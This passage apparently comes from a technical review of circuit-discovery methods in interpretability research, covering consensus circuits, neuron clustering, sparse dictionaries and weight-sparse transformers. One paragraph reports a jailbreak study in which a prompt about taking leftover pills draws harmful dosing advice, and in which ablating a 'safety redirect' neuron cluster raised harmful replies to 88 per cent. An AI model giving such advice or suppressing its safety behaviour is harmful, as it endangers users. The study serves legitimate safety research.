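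To compare whole models, they add up the edges between each pair of layers. CLIP's strongest connections are between deep layers, DINO's are between shallow and middle layers, and the classifier's are mostly between neighbouring layers. Like Liu and Deng's results, these totals cover the whole dictionary but show where the connections are, not what they compute. The maps also capture attention only indirectly, and they describe the CLT rather than the original model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that CLTs worked well when they replaced the last layers of a similar vision transformer, but that performance degraded when they replaced every layer for every patch.

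## Combining circuits from many prompts into one account

Researchers can also find a circuit for each of many prompts and pool the circuits. The pooled circuits show how features work together, which descriptions of single features don't. But two circuits can contain the same step without sharing any features, and pooled circuits can look like one mechanism when the model used several.

### Grouping features that do the same job

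Larger dictionaries make circuits harder to match, because a broad feature tends to break up into narrower ones as the dictionary grows (feature splitting). Feature splitting probably helps explain why no single feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts.

Suppose a model takes the same step on 300 prompts, and the dictionary has split that step into three features, each active on a different 100 prompts. Each feature then appears in only a third of the circuits. A researcher who kept only the features that appear in at least half of the circuits would drop all three and lose the step. If the researcher first grouped the three features into one supernode, the step would appear in every circuit.

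Ameisen and colleagues grouped features into supernodes by hand, one prompt at a time. They merged three "Digital" features for the acronym prompt, but a prompt about capitalisation might require keeping those features apart. A grouping that works for one prompt may be wrong for another, and two people may group the features differently even for the same prompt.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated this step. They worked with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than with dictionary features, although the method would accept either. They describe what a neuron does on each prompt with an "attribution profile", which consists of two lists:

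- how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt
- how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely next token

Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. Let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and c that of their output lists, with negative values replaced by zero. The similarity of the two neurons on that prompt is the harmonic mean

2ac / (a + c)

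which is high only when a and c are both high. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words, so that a is 0.9, but promote mostly different answers, so that c is 0.1. An ordinary average would give 0.5, while the harmonic mean gives 0.18. If they push the answer in opposite directions, the harmonic mean is zero. ADAG averages these scores over all the prompts on which both neurons matter, then sorts the neurons into clusters. A language model writes several descriptions of each cluster, and another model tries to predict the cluster's profile from each description alone. ADAG keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

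Arora and colleagues tested ADAG on a set of questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. With 64 clusters, ADAG almost never grouped neurons with opposite effects together, whereas a standard clustering method did so for 10.3 per cent of the pairs within its clusters. ADAG's clusters still weren't very distinct. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better items fit their own cluster than the nearest other one, was only 0.19.

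The automatic descriptions did well compared with a human expert's. For eight supernodes that people had made earlier, the expert's descriptions predicted the input lists with an average correlation of 0.78 and the output lists with 0.65. The language model's descriptions scored 0.77 and 0.81, but each was the best of 20 attempts.

On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. When Arora and colleagues switched off a cluster labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 per cent. We would expect this if the model computes the state and then its capital. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Switching off most of the other clusters individually had little effect.

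These experiments show that the clusters affect the answer, but not that the boundaries between them are in the right places. The label "Dallas Texas" suggests that one cluster contains both the city and the state, which people had put in separate supernodes. The separation matters because the interesting claim about this circuit is that the model gets from the city to the state in a separate step. The researchers also set the number of clusters by hand, and a different number would move the boundaries.

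ADAG's similarity score has another weakness when features have split, because it gives two features a similarity of zero if they never matter on the same prompt. The three features in the example with 300 prompts would have zero similarity to one another, even though they do the same job. ADAG could still group them if other features resembled all three, but this isn't guaranteed. The problem is probably smaller for neurons, which are active on more inputs than dictionary features.

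ADAG is more useful for comparing variants of one prompt. Arora and colleagues studied a known jailbreak in which a user with five leftover pills is in a hurry and has forgotten which to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. Earlier researchers had written 150 variants of the prompt, with success rates from 0 to 88.5 per cent. ADAG sorted the neurons from all the variants into 20 clusters. The original prompt produced harmful advice in 28 per cent of replies, and Arora and colleagues tested the effect of changing one cluster at a time on that prompt.

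Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised that to 88 per cent. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 per cent. Across the variants, the jailbreak succeeded less often when the safety cluster contributed more (a correlation of −0.70) and more often when the "ridiculous" cluster did (0.71). The experiments and correlations agree, so these clusters probably influence whether this family of prompts succeeds. However, the experiments covered only the original prompt, and switching off the safety cluster also made 21 per cent of replies incoherent, compared with 5 per cent normally. We can't infer that other jailbreaks work the same way.

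### Consensus circuits

If the units are the same on every prompt, as neurons and attention heads are, researchers can combine circuits from many prompts into a consensus circuit. They find a circuit for each prompt and keep the units that appear in at least a chosen fraction of the circuits.

Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}, and the threshold is two-thirds. Unit a appears in all three and b in two, while the others appear only once, so the consensus circuit is {a, b}. It covers two-thirds of the first circuit, two-thirds of the second and one-third of the third. The average of these shares is called reuse:

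(2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/9 ≈ 0.56

If the threshold were 100 per cent, the consensus circuit would be {a} and reuse would fall to 0.33. Neither {a, b} nor {a} is the circuit for any of the three prompts. And {a, b} would look much the same whether the third prompt used a slight variation on the usual method or a completely different one.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured reuse on a large scale. They used five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, true-or-false logic and science questions, with 1,000 prompts per task. For each prompt they needed an altered version with a different answer. Their main method, EAP-IG, then gives every unit a score:

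(activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original) × (average rate at which the right answer's log-probability changes with the activation)

Each unit's score estimates how much the answer would change if the researchers swapped in the altered activation, without a separate experiment for each unit. The 10 per cent of units with the highest scores on a prompt form the circuit for that prompt. The consensus circuit for a task contains the units that appear in at least half of the task's circuits.

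Median reuse was 88.6 per cent for whole components (attention heads and entire MLPs) and 3.9 per cent for individual neurons. If every circuit were a random tenth of the units, reuse would be zero, because each unit would appear in only about a tenth of the circuits and none would pass the threshold. Reuse among neurons is therefore above chance, but almost all of each prompt's neuron circuit is missing from the consensus.

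The high reuse figure for components is less impressive than it sounds. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit contains 24 components, and for addition an average of 23.7 of them are MLPs, out of only 26 in the model. Any two sets of 24 MLPs chosen from 26 share at least 22, so high reuse is almost guaranteed. Saying that addition uses nearly every MLP also explains little about how the model adds.

A consensus circuit should also be specific, meaning that it should matter more for its own task than for others. Li and Subramani tested this by removing each task's circuit and measuring how far accuracy on that task fell. They compared this drop with the average drop on the same task when they removed the circuits for the other five tasks. For components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

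This is partly because the component circuits overlap so much. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appear in the consensus circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLPs and three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. These look like general-purpose parts that the model needs for almost any task. Addition is a partial exception, because it also depends on components of its own. Removing the components that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy on addition by 95 per cent and on other tasks by 25 per cent.

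So a consensus circuit made of components can show which parts a task needs, but usually not what distinguishes that task from others. One made of neurons does distinguish the task. When Li and Subramani removed such a circuit, accuracy fell further than when they removed an equal number of random neurons, and the difference was about half of normal accuracy. But a consensus circuit made of neurons leaves out most of what happens on any particular prompt.

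The scoring method also makes a large difference. Li and Subramani repeated the work with a second method, relevance patching. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. Someone comparing circuits from papers that used different methods could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the tasks.

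### Consensus circuits made of features

We might hope that dictionary features would combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. In an appendix, Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs with about 16,000 features at each of its 26 layers. The figures for neurons and features are averages over the six tasks, and specificity is the extra loss from removing a task's own circuit, as a share of normal accuracy:

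| Unit | Reuse | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |

Features behave much like neurons. Most of their advantage in reuse comes from addition, where reuse is 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. The feature circuits are much smaller, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons, so they would at least be easier to read.

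Feature splitting could explain the low reuse, since it spreads one step over several features. Li and Subramani checked by using dictionaries four times as large on the three tasks with the highest reuse. Reuse stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition, which suggests that splitting isn't the main cause, at least between these two sizes. But the smaller dictionary could already have split the important features, and Li and Subramani didn't group features before counting them or test cross-layer transcoders.

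A consensus circuit can be misleading, as it is for indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and should continue with "Mary". When the researchers removed all 256 features in the consensus circuit, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. But when they removed each prompt's own most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely.

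Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. Template features pass the threshold easily because all the prompts follow a similar pattern. The features that do the task fall below it because they depend on the names. Counting alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds, so researchers have to remove the consensus circuit and check that the model gets worse.

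### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Passing a test of that kind still doesn't show that a pooled circuit describes one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In the entity binding task, the model gets a prompt that puts the key in box D and the rose in box C, and has to output what box D contains. They averaged the importance of each connection between components over all the prompts and kept the top 5 per cent of connections.

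They then measured faithfulness, which here is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives when only the circuit operates normally. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a score of 0 is no better than having no circuit at all. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
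| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit each fail on the other task's prompts, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Of its connections, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, which readers can't tell from the faithfulness scores alone.

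The prompts for a single task could also be a mixture, and this is easier to overlook than a mixture of addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentence about Mary and John or changing the position of the box in the list. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than random variation would explain.

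They tested 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs, only one did, and in 7, neither did. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

The total of 43 out of 136 depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because 101 of the pairs are variants of entity binding. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. Pairs in which only one circuit transferred are harder to interpret, because one mechanism could include the other. The experiment shows that we can't assume a task has one mechanism just because it has one name, but it doesn't measure how often tasks have several.

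### Sorting prompts before pooling them

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, they list which connections mattered and compress the list to 20 numbers, then cluster the prompts by these numbers. They use the usual method to find a separate circuit for each cluster.

When the prompts came from different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task, even though the clustering method had no task labels. In GPT-2 small, for example, four clusters contained only sentences about who gave what to whom, and three contained only repeated sequences. Circuits from random groups of the same prompts showed no such division.

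The method worked less well within a single task. In the 7 pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred to the other variant, it mostly kept the two variants apart, and in 4 of them each cluster's circuit clearly explained a different variant. Random groups showed a boundary in 2 of the 7. In the other 129 pairs, clustering did not consistently beat random grouping. The researchers had also specified the number of variants in advance. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, which seems right.

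In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found clearer groups by looking at what attention heads receive as well as which heads take part. For each head that attends to a word, they trace the earlier components that caused this and the directions in which those components wrote. They call each pair of component and direction a signal. Their method needs no altered prompts or replacement model, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal.

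On indirect object identification, the circuits for GPT-2 small fall into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. The circuits for Pythia-160M, another small model, fall into more clusters, which depend on the sentence's wording. Differences between prompts that affect one model's circuits may not affect another's, even on the same task, so a researcher can't find the right groups just by thinking about the task.

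In both of GPT-2's clusters, the same attention head moves the right name to the end of the sentence, but it finds the name in different ways. If the right name comes second, the head receives a signal automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair", while if the name comes first, the head relies on more general signals about parallel structures. A consensus circuit made of heads would include this head for both kinds of sentence and hide the difference. High reuse of components therefore doesn't show that they do the same thing each time.

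Franco and colleagues also summarise a cluster by choosing the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, instead of averaging the circuits. The model used this circuit on a real prompt, so it can't be a mixture of circuits, as {a, b} might be in the earlier example. But it leaves out anything the model does differently on other prompts in the cluster, so it represents the cluster less well the more the circuits vary.

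They then traced the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, and more closely related languages had more similar circuits. Four languages give only six pairs to compare, so this is suggestive at best. Still, it is another case where the model reuses components but the signals between them vary.

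### Different circuits for the same computation

The opposite mistake is to see two mechanisms where there is only one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple copying task. The prompt contains a sequence of unrelated words and then repeats the start of it, and the model has to predict the word that came next the first time. The researchers made four sets of prompts, each using words of a different frequency, from rare to very common, and a fifth with a natural mix. They found three circuits for each set in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

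Two circuits for the same set of words overlapped slightly more than two circuits for different sets, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Many connections appeared in the circuits for only one set. On their own, these results could suggest that the models copy rare words and common words by different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues then tested the connections that seemed specific to one set, such as rare words, by adding them to the connections found for all five sets. Depending on the model, this improved copying of the other sets 81 to 97 per cent as much as it improved copying of the set the connections seemed specific to. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the added connections appeared in all three circuits for their own set. These connections seem to result mostly from chance variation in the search.

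The circuits for one set varied just as much. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts used to find the others. A model often has several routes that can carry the same information, and the search method removes connections one at a time until removing any more would do damage. If either of two routes is enough, the method may keep different routes on different runs.

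This directly affects consensus circuits. In the largest model, the connections found for all five sets (the strict consensus) recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found for at least three sets closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. Suppose a step can use route p or route q, and each of five circuits keeps exactly one. If some keep p and others keep q, the strict consensus includes neither, and the pooled circuit breaks. A majority rule always keeps a working route, because one of the two must appear in at least three of the five circuits.

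The search could have missed real differences, so Makou and colleagues tested it on small networks trained to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. It found two mechanisms in these networks. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects gave much the same result as the main experiment on copying. The study therefore supports the claim that the language models copy common and rare words in the same way, at the level of connections between components. It didn't examine the features inside those components, which could differ between common and rare words.

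This result fits better with that of Rai and colleagues than the two titles suggest. Their tasks also included completing repeated sequences, which is much the same task, and all 9 pairs of circuits for it transferred in both directions. The failures came from other tasks, mostly ones whose prompts differed in structure as well as vocabulary. In both studies, overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way. Researchers therefore have to test each circuit on the other's prompts to find out whether the two are different mechanisms.

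Even that test needs careful interpretation, because one-way transfer can occur without a second mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the two rarer sets were 92.1 per cent accurate on the two more common sets, while circuits for the more common sets were only 71.7 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the circuits for rare words. The circuits in the 136 pairs were all the same size relative to the model, so size can't explain those results, but one variant could still need more of a shared mechanism than another.

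A test can also be too lenient. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five sets, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points, which would have made a badly incomplete pooled circuit look nearly perfect.

### A shared core of features

For dictionary features, the evidence for a shared core is weaker. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used CLTs to make attribution graphs that explain why a linear probe's score was high. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept, such as toxicity, from a model's activations. Because these graphs are traced back from the probe's score rather than from the next token, as is usual, they can cover a concept that is represented in the activations but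 not mentioned in the output.

Palit and colleagues studied toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using 100 prompts for each. The graphs varied a lot from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. They interpret this as a core that the graphs share despite the variation.

A random feature is a weak baseline, because most features in a large dictionary appear in hardly any graphs. The researchers had also chosen the recurring features because they predicted the probe's score across the prompts, which a feature in only one or two graphs could hardly do. They didn't remove the recurring features as a group to test whether the score depended on them. Their ablations were meant to separate features that affect the probe from features that affect the next token.

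Several of the recurring features also seem to describe the dataset rather than the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects the kind of text. Another feature appeared in the graphs for 71 reasoning prompts and in none of those for simple recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are typical of the wording of the reasoning questions. Something similar happened with the 256 shared features in the sentences about Mary and John. Toxicity is a better case, because two features that respond to insults and slurs account for much of the probe's score.

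The recurrence counts support the limited claim that some of the same features are involved on many prompts from one dataset. To show that these features form the core of a mechanism, researchers would need to remove them and also test them on prompts from a different source.

### Learning the links by regression

CircuitLasso learns links between features by sparse regression over many prompts, so its links come from the whole collection at once. In a regression of this kind, researchers record how active the features are on each prompt and look for a formula that predicts one feature's activation, t, from the activations of possible sources, s₁, s₂ and so on. They choose the weights w to minimise

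Σ (t − w₀ − w₁s₁ − w₂s₂ − …)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where the sum runs over the prompts. The squared term rewards accurate predictions. The other term charges for every link, much as an SAE's training charges for active features, and it sets most of the weights to exactly zero. The links that remain form a short list that a person can read.

Unlike TWERA, regression can detect a source that switches its target off completely. In the earlier invented example, the "can't answer" feature has an activation of 5 when the "known person" feature is off, and 0 when the "known person" feature has an activation of 4. Regression on these two cases gives a weight of −5/4, or −1.25, before the penalty shrinks it slightly. This estimate has the correct sign, but it is smaller in magnitude than the true weight of −2 because the ReLU stops the activation from falling below zero.

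It can also help with split features. If three narrow features each activate the same target on different prompts, each can have its own link, even if none of them appears in half of the prompts. The activations also reflect everything the model did, including the information its attention heads moved, so a link can capture influence that has no direct virtual weight.

A regression alone can't establish causes. Suppose a "Texas" feature activates both a "say Austin" feature and a "cowboy" feature, and "cowboy" has no effect on "say Austin". If "Texas" and "cowboy" are always active together at the same strength, the regression could link either one to "say Austin". To find out which one matters, researchers would have to suppress each feature in turn or check whether the link has a matching path in the weights.

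Regression can also give misleading weights when prompts use different mechanisms. If a source has a weight of 2 on half of the prompts and no influence on the other half, a single regression over all of them will give a weight of about 1, which is wrong for every prompt. So a learned link supports a prediction about how two features vary together on similar prompts, and the prompts may need to be sorted by mechanism first.

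## Training for few connections

CircuitLasso finds a short list of links because its regression penalizes each one. Researchers can apply the same kind of penalty earlier, while training a dictionary or even the language model itself. They try to learn features that need few connections, rather than filtering out useless weights afterwards. But this kind of training always changes something, so the result may describe a different model that is easier to read than the original.

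### A dictionary with switches on its connections

Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, trained a CLT together with SAEs for the outputs of the attention layers, and gave every virtual weight V a switch M that is either 0 or 1. Leaving out biases and attention, the input to a feature is

Σ M × V × (activation of the earlier feature)

where the sum runs over all earlier features. The switches stay the same for every text, so two features are either always connected or never connected.

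Training works by small adjustments, but a switch that is either 0 or 1 can't be adjusted gradually. Drori therefore stored a number between 0 and 1 for each switch, turned the switch on if the number was above 0.5, and let training adjust the number as if it were the switch itself.

Each training step runs the dictionaries in two ways. In the ordinary pass, every dictionary reads the original model's activations. In the sparse pass, a feature gets its input only from the initial residual stream and from earlier features whose switches are on. The sparse pass borrows the attention patterns and the rescaling from the original model but computes everything else itself. The loss has four terms:

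- the reconstruction error of the ordinary pass
- the reconstruction error of the sparse pass
- a faithfulness term, which keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one
- a charge for every switch that is on

Drori gives two reasons for keeping the ordinary pass. Without it, mistakes in the first layers of the sparse pass would corrupt everything after them early in training. The sparse pass could also learn to reproduce the model's activations by a completely different mechanism, which is harder when each dictionary works from the real activations.

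In principle, the switches preserve a kind of connection that co-activation scores miss, in which one feature completely suppresses another. The penalty turns off weights that do nothing, but a suppressing weight stays on because the reconstruction would get worse without it.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers, using dictionaries of 4,096 features with 16 active at a time. A higher penalty on the switches left fewer connections but increased the error. In the run Drori examined most closely, the median feature had about 100 connections. Many of the features and connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies, especially the parts about education, traced back to features for words like "university" and "faculty".

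But the error was high even with every switch on, partly because mistakes accumulate from layer to layer. Many features were also dead, meaning they were never active on about a million tokens of test text. Ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way had a similar problem, so the switches are probably not the main cause, though even more features were dead in the sparse pass.

A hundred connections per feature is still a lot to read. One feature that responds to capitalised words after "of" had 169, most of them to features for "of" in different contexts. Feature splitting had turned what should have been one connection into well over a hundred. Drori expected clear gains only below about 20 connections per feature. Drori also doubted that these results were much more informative than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but had not compared the two.

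The method also uses a lot of memory. Each pair of dictionaries needs 4,096² switches, or about 17 million. With two dictionaries in each of six layers, the total is about a billion switches, 14 times the number of parameters in the model. Drori suggested using co-activation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections for each feature and training switches only for those. This would save memory but could again miss connections where one feature inhibits another.

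Drori later proposed calculating weights only from the 16 active features to the 1,600 or so features closest to being active in the ordinary pass. That would require about 26,000 weights per token and dictionary pair instead of 17 million. This method could still miss a feature if suppression pushed it too far from being active.

The masked CLT is meant to explain an existing model, and the faithfulness term helps it do so. But its errors are so high that it approximates that model poorly, and nobody can yet tell whether the missing connections were useless or the dictionary failed to learn what they do.

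### Sparse connections through one MLP

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, had already tried to make connections sparse while leaving the original MLP in place. They trained one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output. As Dunefsky and colleagues had pointed out, the strength of a connection between two such features varies from text to text. Farnik and colleagues accepted this and penalised the strengths on each token:

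loss = (error of the first SAE) + (error of the second SAE) + (λ/k²) Σ |J|

Here J is the rate at which an output feature's activation changes with an input feature's activation. The full table of these rates is called the Jacobian. The number of features active in each SAE is k.

With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But each SAE keeps only its k largest activations, so at most k × k entries can be non-zero, or 1,024 when k is 32. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, about six minutes longer than training two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

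In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobian, while accuracy fell only slightly and the features' interpretability scores stayed similar. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. Its Jacobian was less sparse, and the penalty increased the sparsity less. This suggests that the sparsity partly reflects something the model learned, because a penalty that simply made any network sparse should have worked about as well on random weights.

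A rate of change describes only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested larger ones. They reduced an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5) and compared the effect with the prediction from J. The effect nearly matched the prediction for 97.7 per cent of pairs.

A Jacobian SAE can connect an output feature to a few inputs on one token and to a different few on the next, so its connections are not global. Drori's switches allow only one set of connections for all texts, which is a much stricter requirement.

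The gain also looks smaller on an independent test. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) removed connections between dictionaries, starting with the least important, and measured how quickly the model's predictions changed. On a toy model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian SAEs scored only 8.5 per cent better than ordinary ones overall. They did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last, although poor tuning probably explains the first-layer result. Jacobian SAEs also could not be trained effectively across whole transformer blocks, which include attention.

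Fillingham and colleagues proposed an alternative called a staircase SAE, in which each layer's dictionary contains all the features of the earlier layers plus some new ones, so a feature that persists from layer to layer needs no duplicates. They report an improvement of about 60 per cent over ordinary SAEs, but this is relative to the number of possible connections, and staircase SAEs have more of those. Without that adjustment, staircase SAEs scored better than ordinary SAEs across the feedforward block in the first layer and worse in the other three.

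Of all these methods, Jacobian SAEs stay closest to the existing model, because the original MLP still does the computation between the dictionaries. But each one covers a single MLP, and its connections are specific to each token.

### Models with almost all their weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained new, small transformers on Python code in a way that made them easier to read. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. They kept every weight at first and gradually lowered the share, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited how many of the model's activations could be non-zero, to about one in four.

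In a model trained to have few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many neurons or dimensions would use up scarce connections, so training favors keeping it in one place. The remaining weights can adapt to the loss of the others during training, unlike when the least effective weights are removed from a finished model.

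To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they learned an on-off switch for every node. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where the model reads from or writes to one dimension of the stream. A switched-off node keeps its average activation from the training text. They looked for the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15 on the task, equivalent to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models of the same general ability, measured by loss on ordinary code.

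One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron's output marks any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another's is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to decide where to attend, so it attends to the opening mark.
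3. The head copies the second signal from there to the end of the string. A positive value promotes a double mark, and a negative value promotes a single one.

This includes why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the circuit by reading the weights, without any prompts for the task.

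The researchers were less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some less important parts have another 1,217.

The bracket circuit, however, provides the best evidence that these explanations are right. A model that averages instead of counting should make mistakes on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40. The full model did start closing long nested lists with a single bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close a simple list with two.

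Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to read the weights of weight-sparse models without choosing a task first. They removed one MLP weight at a time, found where the model's predictions changed in ordinary training text, and asked a language model to describe those places with a short program. In one sparse model, for example, a weight mattered mainly near words like "called" and "shouted". To pass, a description had to cover at most half of all positions. On new text, restoring the weight only where the description applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of its effect on the loss, and restoring it only in the other positions had to recover at most 25 per cent.

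By their strictest measure, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. The descriptions that pass cover only when a weight matters, so a reader would still have to work out what it does in those cases.

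### The cost of sparse models, and bridges to dense ones

Fewer non-zero weights make circuits smaller but make the model worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues could improve both circuit size and prediction by making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. However, they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both problems.

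These circuits therefore explain a different, easier model, and OpenAI doesn't expect to train its most capable models this way. In a forum post about the paper, Gao wrote that the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, from which researchers could learn how such models work in general. This would help with other models only if dense and sparse models solve problems in similar ways. Gao and colleagues found that both kinds of model mostly have trouble with the same tokens, but two models can make similar mistakes for different reasons.

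They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and MLP. Computations that switch from one model to the other partway through have to give nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone.

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal to "single" and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. So the dense model seems to represent both signals in a way that the bridges can map to, though the experiments don't show that it computes them in the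 same steps as the sparse model.

Another option is to split an existing model's weights into sparse parts. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B then reads from a few coordinates of the layer's input and writes to a few coordinates of its output. For single matrices, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders while using less than 1 per cent of the data, and its circuits usually needed fewer connections. It also worked when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in GPT-2 small, but only after they retrained the non-zero values.

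This approach stays much closer to an existing model than training a sparse one does, but the coordinates may mean nothing. GPT-2's training, unlike Gao and colleagues', did not push the model to give individual dimensions a clear meaning. A unit with only five connections is still hard to interpret if nobody knows what its five inputs represent.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori repeated the main experiments on sparse models and then examined the circuits more closely, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The models had two layers and had learned from short stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, this was true of only some of them. The circuits also looked interpretable. But Drori found four signs that they did not match what the full models were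 doing:

- **A nonsense task.** After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct continuation is "she". Drori looked for a circuit that would instead say "when" after female names and "is" after male ones. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attends equally to every word, and gets the right answer only because the remaining nodes carry almost no signal except on names.
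- **Changed roles.** One node is active in the full model on male names. In the pruned circuit, it has a negative activation on female names instead.
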